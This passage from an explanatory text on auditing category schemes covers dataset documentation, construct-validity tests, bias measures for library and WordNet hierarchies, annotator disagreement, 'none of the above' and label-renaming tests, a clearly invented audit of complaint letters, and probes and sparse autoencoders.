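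Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to write datasheets by hand, because answering the questions might lead them to change their plans. They warned that a datasheet does not demonstrate a dataset's construct validity, though it may reveal a lack of it.

Database creators often don't say where their categories came from. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) reviews the documentation of 92 image databases used in research on faces. In 33 of them, every image had a gender label, and 15 of those also had race labels. Only 2 of the 33 gave a source for their gender categories, and 3 of the 15 gave one for race. One database, PubFig, had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for "female" or "attractive man". The creators of another, MORPH, found 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent. They settled some cases by majority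 and some by looking at the photographs, and labelled the rest "Other". A developer who downloads only the finished labels can't see how these cases were decided.

Users of a dataset may not hear of a problem even after somebody has documented it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets used in fairness research. The third most popular was German Credit, a set of loan records that many researchers use to test for discrimination by sex. A 2019 report had already shown that the records don't reliably identify the applicants' sex.

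*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public repositories document a dataset's uses most fully and its collection and processing least. Categories usually enter a dataset during collection and processing, so an auditor may have to find old forms and codebooks or write to the dataset's creators. Even with a complete history, the auditor still has to judge whether the scheme suits its present use.

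### Testing what a label measures

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; conference version 2021) adapts the social sciences' tests of construct validity for software. It starts with reliability, or whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. A computer model of teacher effectiveness appeared to fail this test when it scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The paper then divides validity into seven aspects.

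| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Medical costs depend on access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Cost-based scores of medical need also reflected race |
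| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally ill |
| Hypothesis | Does it reproduce known findings? | Income would mostly reproduce the link between social status and health, but not for rich students with low incomes |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Patients who need help may miss out |

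These tests require a written definition of what the label should measure, and several also require a second measure for comparison. The second measure can have the same flaw as the first. For example, COMPAS, American software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with other arrest-based programs' scores, even though all of these programs count false arrests and miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so this step produces an argument about the label rather than a pass or a fail.

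Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to generative AI in *Position*. They distinguish between everything people might mean by a concept, the explicit definition a tester adopts, the tools that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. Suppose a company wants to know how often a chatbot demeans social groups. It might choose to study women, people over 40 and disabled people, define demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals, and have annotators (people who label examples) count those patterns.

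The definition is in ordinary language, so people who cannot read code can dispute it before anyone builds the test. Disabled people, for example, might point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues found that two popular benchmarks for stereotyping lacked such a definition, so annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

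In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. The review itself relied on a category scheme, and when second reviewers read 46 of the papers, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.524, which is moderate at best.

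### Measuring slant in a hierarchy

An auditor can measure how much room a scheme with levels gives to different subjects. In *Quantifying Bias in Hierarchical Category Systems* (2024), Warburton, Kemp and colleagues applied three measures to the Dewey and Library of Congress schemes. They labelled categories in religion, history, and language and literature as western or non-western wherever the answer was clear, then counted the categories on each side. For the highest labelled category in each branch, they also measured how far down the scheme it sat and counted its subcategories.

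| Measure | Congress, western | Congress, non-western | Dewey, western | Dewey, non-western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled categories | 62% | 38% | 69% | 31% |
| Average depth of starting categories | 2.28 | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.57 |
| Average subcategories under each | 43.9 | 36.7 | 198.5 | 66.7 |

The researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see which differences chance could produce. The gap in subcategories was well within that range for the Library of Congress but far outside it for Dewey's religion class. There, western starting categories had an average of 196.7 subcategories each, and non-western ones had 22.5.

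Librarians might attribute the gap between western and non-western categories to their larger holdings of western books. Warburton and colleagues compared the average percentage of books per category and concluded that holdings do not fully explain the gap. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, for the starting categories, each reported percentage is 100 divided by the number of such categories (11.1% for the nine western ones in Dewey's religion class), regardless of how many books there are. The study's borrowing figures are better evidence about demand. In 2007, readers at Ohio's academic libraries borrowed 44% of the available non-western books on religion and 28% of the western ones.

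The team also compared where the two schemes put the same books by men and women. In both schemes, men's books were usually spread more evenly than women's across a category's subdivisions. Categories with this pattern outnumbered those with the opposite pattern by 2.34 to 1 in Dewey and 1.80 to 1 in the Library of Congress scheme. Since both schemes classified the same books, the difference between the ratios probably comes from the schemes.

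The method also works on WordNet, which has 398 synsets for domestic mammals and 344 for wild ones, although less than 1% of mammal species are domestic. Domestic species have 20 subcategories each on average, compared with 0.13 for wild species. This imbalance makes sense in a dictionary, since people talk about dog breeds more than kinds of shrew, but it would work badly for a wildlife camera.

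An auditor needs the whole hierarchy in machine-readable form and two groups to compare. The researchers had to decide what counted as western (they classed Islam as non-western), and their records of authors' gender had only two values. Treating equal space for both groups as fair is also an assumption. The measures don't detect demeaning category names or categories missing from the hierarchy.

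### Reading disagreement between annotators

When two people give an example different labels, one of them may have made a mistake, or the category scheme may not make clear which label applies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and "signal" when it arises because the task draws on people's own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task, the annotators and the interactions among them. For instance, annotators from different social groups may label an ambiguous sentence differently.

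Auditors need each annotator's individual answers to tell the causes of disagreement apart, but many datasets keep only the majority vote. If annotators keep swapping the same two labels, the definitions probably overlap. If one annotator differs from everyone else across the whole list, the problem may be that person or their training. "Does not fit" answers that cluster on similar examples suggest a missing category.

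*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) looked for patterns in how readers disagreed about the emotions in 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Some readers applied labels more broadly than others, and some drew particular boundaries between labels differently. Missing answers and abstentions could also look like disagreement. Recording only the share of readers who chose each label lost these patterns, because it left out which labels each reader had chosen together.

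Auditors can also use a "none" option to check whether annotators disagree because a category is missing. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators and a classifier sorted 120 interventions into five types, such as "data provision" and "factual correction". Only the annotators could answer "none", which one did for seven items and the other for one. Without those items, the annotators' kappa was still only 0.23, so a missing category was not the main problem. They often disagreed about whether an item was "data provision" or "synthesis and reframing". The researchers blamed the scheme, which is plausible. But one annotator used "synthesis and reframing" more than twice as often as the other, and with only two annotators, it is hard to tell whether the definition was vague or the annotators had different habits.

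*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used a classifier to match passages from online platforms' terms and conditions to the categories of an EU database on content moderation. For 23 of 75 passages, the classifier assigned a category and the annotator did not. With only one annotator, the researchers could not tell whether the categories were vague, the classifier was wrong or the annotator was unreliable.

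### Testing cases that fit no category

An auditor can also give the model cases that fit none of the scheme's categories, first with the usual list of options and then with "none of these" added. The first run shows which categories the model puts these cases in, and the second shows whether it can recognise that they don't fit. The test must also include ordinary cases, because otherwise a model that always answered "none of these" would get a perfect score.

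Researchers have tested image classifiers on unknown categories for years, but much of the evidence on language models is recent. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". Scores typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's score dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer instead, the models' ranking barely changed, so its presence alone probably did not cause the drop.

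*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) withheld the correct answer from 30% of its multiple-choice questions about farm images. Most models guessed, and they almost never chose "I don't know", though they chose "None of the above" more often when it was correct. When the alternatives were implausible, the models chose "None of the above" more often, even when the right answer was listed. A test with easy alternatives therefore overstates how well a model detects a missing diagnosis.

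Newer models have surpassed those in both studies, so an auditor should reuse the design but measure the rates again. The test also covers only those cases that don't fit the categories which someone thought to include. Real letters or photographs are a better source than invented ones because they contain problems the auditor would not have imagined.

### Swapping the scheme

The most direct way to see how much a category scheme matters is to change it and count how many decisions change. OpenAI's researchers did this when they added "child" to CLIP's list of categories. A related method is to compare classifiers trained on different face datasets. With a language model, changing the scheme may take only a new prompt. The auditor should first run the original prompt twice, since some answers may change even with the same prompt.

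*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested systems in which a developer gives each option a short name, such as "billing", and a written definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The researchers put the decision rule only in the definitions, so the names should have made no difference. Renaming the options still changed the decisions of every system except VON, which never passes the names to its model. The affected systems included an ordinary language model. A company that rewrites a definition but keeps a misleading name may therefore fix less than it expects.

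*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports the effect of renaming as flips per hundred decisions, a unit that other auditors could adopt. It also tested longer lists, and one small model's accuracy fell from 85% with 20 options to 2% with 50. The definitions for the longer list did not fit in the space the software allowed, so the software cut them all. An auditor who saw only the final answers might have blamed the new categories for the drop.

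If the new scheme divides the cases differently, its labels will not match the old ones, so the auditor has to compare consequences, such as who receives an inspection. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness as the target variable, they compared who would qualify for extra care. Counting the changed decisions does not show which scheme is better, and two schemes with the same gap can lead to the same wrong decision.

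### An invented audit of 1,000 complaint letters

In an invented example, an energy company has a language model sort complaint letters under "billing", "meter", "power cut", "contract" or "staff". An auditor takes 1,000 letters, and 120 fit none of the five labels.

Two annotators first sort all 1,000 letters separately, choosing either one of the company's five labels or "does not fit". Both choose "does not fit" for 84 letters, and only one does for another 52. Both use the company's labels for the remaining 864, agreeing on 786 and disagreeing on 78. In 50 of the disagreements, one annotator chooses "billing" and the other "contract", so the boundary between those labels needs a clearer rule. The annotators then discuss the 136 letters that at least one of them marked "does not fit" and decide that 16 belong under existing labels. Of the other 120, 80 come from relatives of customers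 who have died. The overall agreement rate of 87% would not have revealed the unclear boundary or the letters that fit no label.

Next, the auditor runs the company's model. With five labels, it puts 66 of the 120 misfits under "contract", 40 under "billing" and 14 under "staff". With "none of these" added, it uses that label for 54 of the misfits (45%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points) and for 22 of the 880 letters that fit one of the five labels. A clerk who checked only the "none of these" pile would find 76 letters, 54 of them correctly placed, and would miss the other 66 misfits.

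Finally, the auditor changes the scheme, each time starting from the original five labels.

| Change | Letters with a different label |
|---|---|
| None (second run) | 10 |
| Labels listed in reverse order | 17 |
| "Contract" renamed "account changes", same definition | 38 |
| "Death of a customer" added | 95 |

The model gives the new label to 74 of the 80 letters about a death and to nine others that mention one in passing. The other 12 label changes are about as many as a second run would produce without the new label. If the "billing" label triggers an automatic payment reminder, and 30 of the 74 letters previously had that label, 30 bereaved families will no longer receive a reminder. The other 40 letters that did not fit the old labels still have no suitable one. The audit also cannot detect customers who never wrote because the complaint form had no option for their problem.

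### Looking inside the model

The company might also want to know whether its model already distinguishes letters about a death without a label for them. An auditor can test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the distinction from the values the model computes internally. The auditor records these values for letters about a death and for other letters, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A typical probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed using such probes on neural networks in 2016. The classifier that recovered ten image classes from a network trained on five merged labels was also a probe.

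Probes are fairly dependable for showing that information is present, provided the auditor tests them on new letters and checks that they do worse with random labels. They do not show that the model uses the information, so the auditor has to test this by altering the relevant internal values and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Probes also need labelled examples, so they can detect only distinctions that somebody has already named.

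A sparse autoencoder searches for distinctions without such labels. It is a second network that rewrites the model's internal values, x, as a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

where the entries of f cannot be negative and λ sets how strongly the training favours zeros. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as legal language or mentions of a funeral. Researchers call these entries features. Several groups began applying the method to language models in 2023.

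Sparse autoencoders are less dependable than probes as an audit tool. Two of them trained on the same model can find partly different features, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the distinction. A general animal feature may also stay inactive for dogs because a separate dog feature activates instead, which would mislead an auditor studying how the model nests its categories. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that simple probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Autoencoders are most useful for suggesting distinctions to test in other ways. Probes and autoencoders both need access to a model's internal values, which companies rarely give outsiders.

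### The auditor's own categories

Someone still has to name an autoencoder's features, and developers often give that job to another language model. Every step of an audit depends on similar choices. Warburton and colleagues had to define "western", and the invented audit depends on two annotators' idea of what fits. A critic could object that an audit only replaces one set of unexamined categories with another.

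*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeTracer, a tool that puts different words into the same prompt, such as male and female names, and collects hundreds of continuations from the model under test. A helper language model can write the lists of names and sorts the words in the continuations into categories. When the tested model played female characters, it described an ideal chief executive as empathetic and kind. The helper filed some of these traits under "Female Stereotypes", so its category already contained the conclusion the audit was supposed to test.

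Pelossi and colleagues call this reliance on other models a "foundational dependency". Users can edit the word lists and correct the categories, which helps with mistakes they notice. The tool also measures something that depends less on the helper's categories. For a chosen word, it compares the average probabilities that the tested model assigns after each list:

share for list A = P(word | A) / [P(word | A) + P(word | B)]

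If "she" has an average probability of 0.70 after one list of jobs and 0.10 after another, the first list's share of the total is 0.875. Someone still chose the word and the lists, but anyone can repeat the calculation with different ones.

Clustering lets an auditor group examples before naming the groups. *Stable Bias* used it to compare generated portraits without assigning each a gender. It is also one of three ways to look for hidden subclasses in medical images. The auditor still decides what counts as similar, how many clusters to make and what to call them. Rare cases can also disappear. For example, TreeTracer groups continuations by grammatical structure and draws only the most common structures, although its overall statistics include the rest. In the invented audit, clustering might group the 80 letters about deaths together but scatter the 40 unrelated misfits among the other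 groups.

People affected by a system can supply categories that neither its developers nor a clustering program would produce, such as "inspirational". Their descriptions are most useful before the auditor has fixed the definitions. Wallach and colleagues warn that people consulted only afterwards may feel excluded, and that choosing some groups to study gives others lower priority. A few interviews cannot show how common a problem is, and people who do not know that a system has classified them cannot describe what it did.

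Someone also has to group the descriptions, and careful people group them differently. In *VisTaxa* (2025), three coders built a taxonomy of historical charts from scratch. One split bar charts into subtypes, while the others left them together because there were fewer than 20. The coders agreed on a set of categories after discussion, but still labelled some images differently.

The objection is therefore right that every audit uses categories, but some findings depend on them much less than others. If renaming an option changes the result for 38 letters and a second run changes it for only 10, the auditor's view of what the letters are about does not affect those counts. Judging whether a letter "fits" depends heavily on that view. For such judgments, a second auditor can write a separate scheme before seeing the first, and the two can publish both schemes and the letters they disagree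 on.
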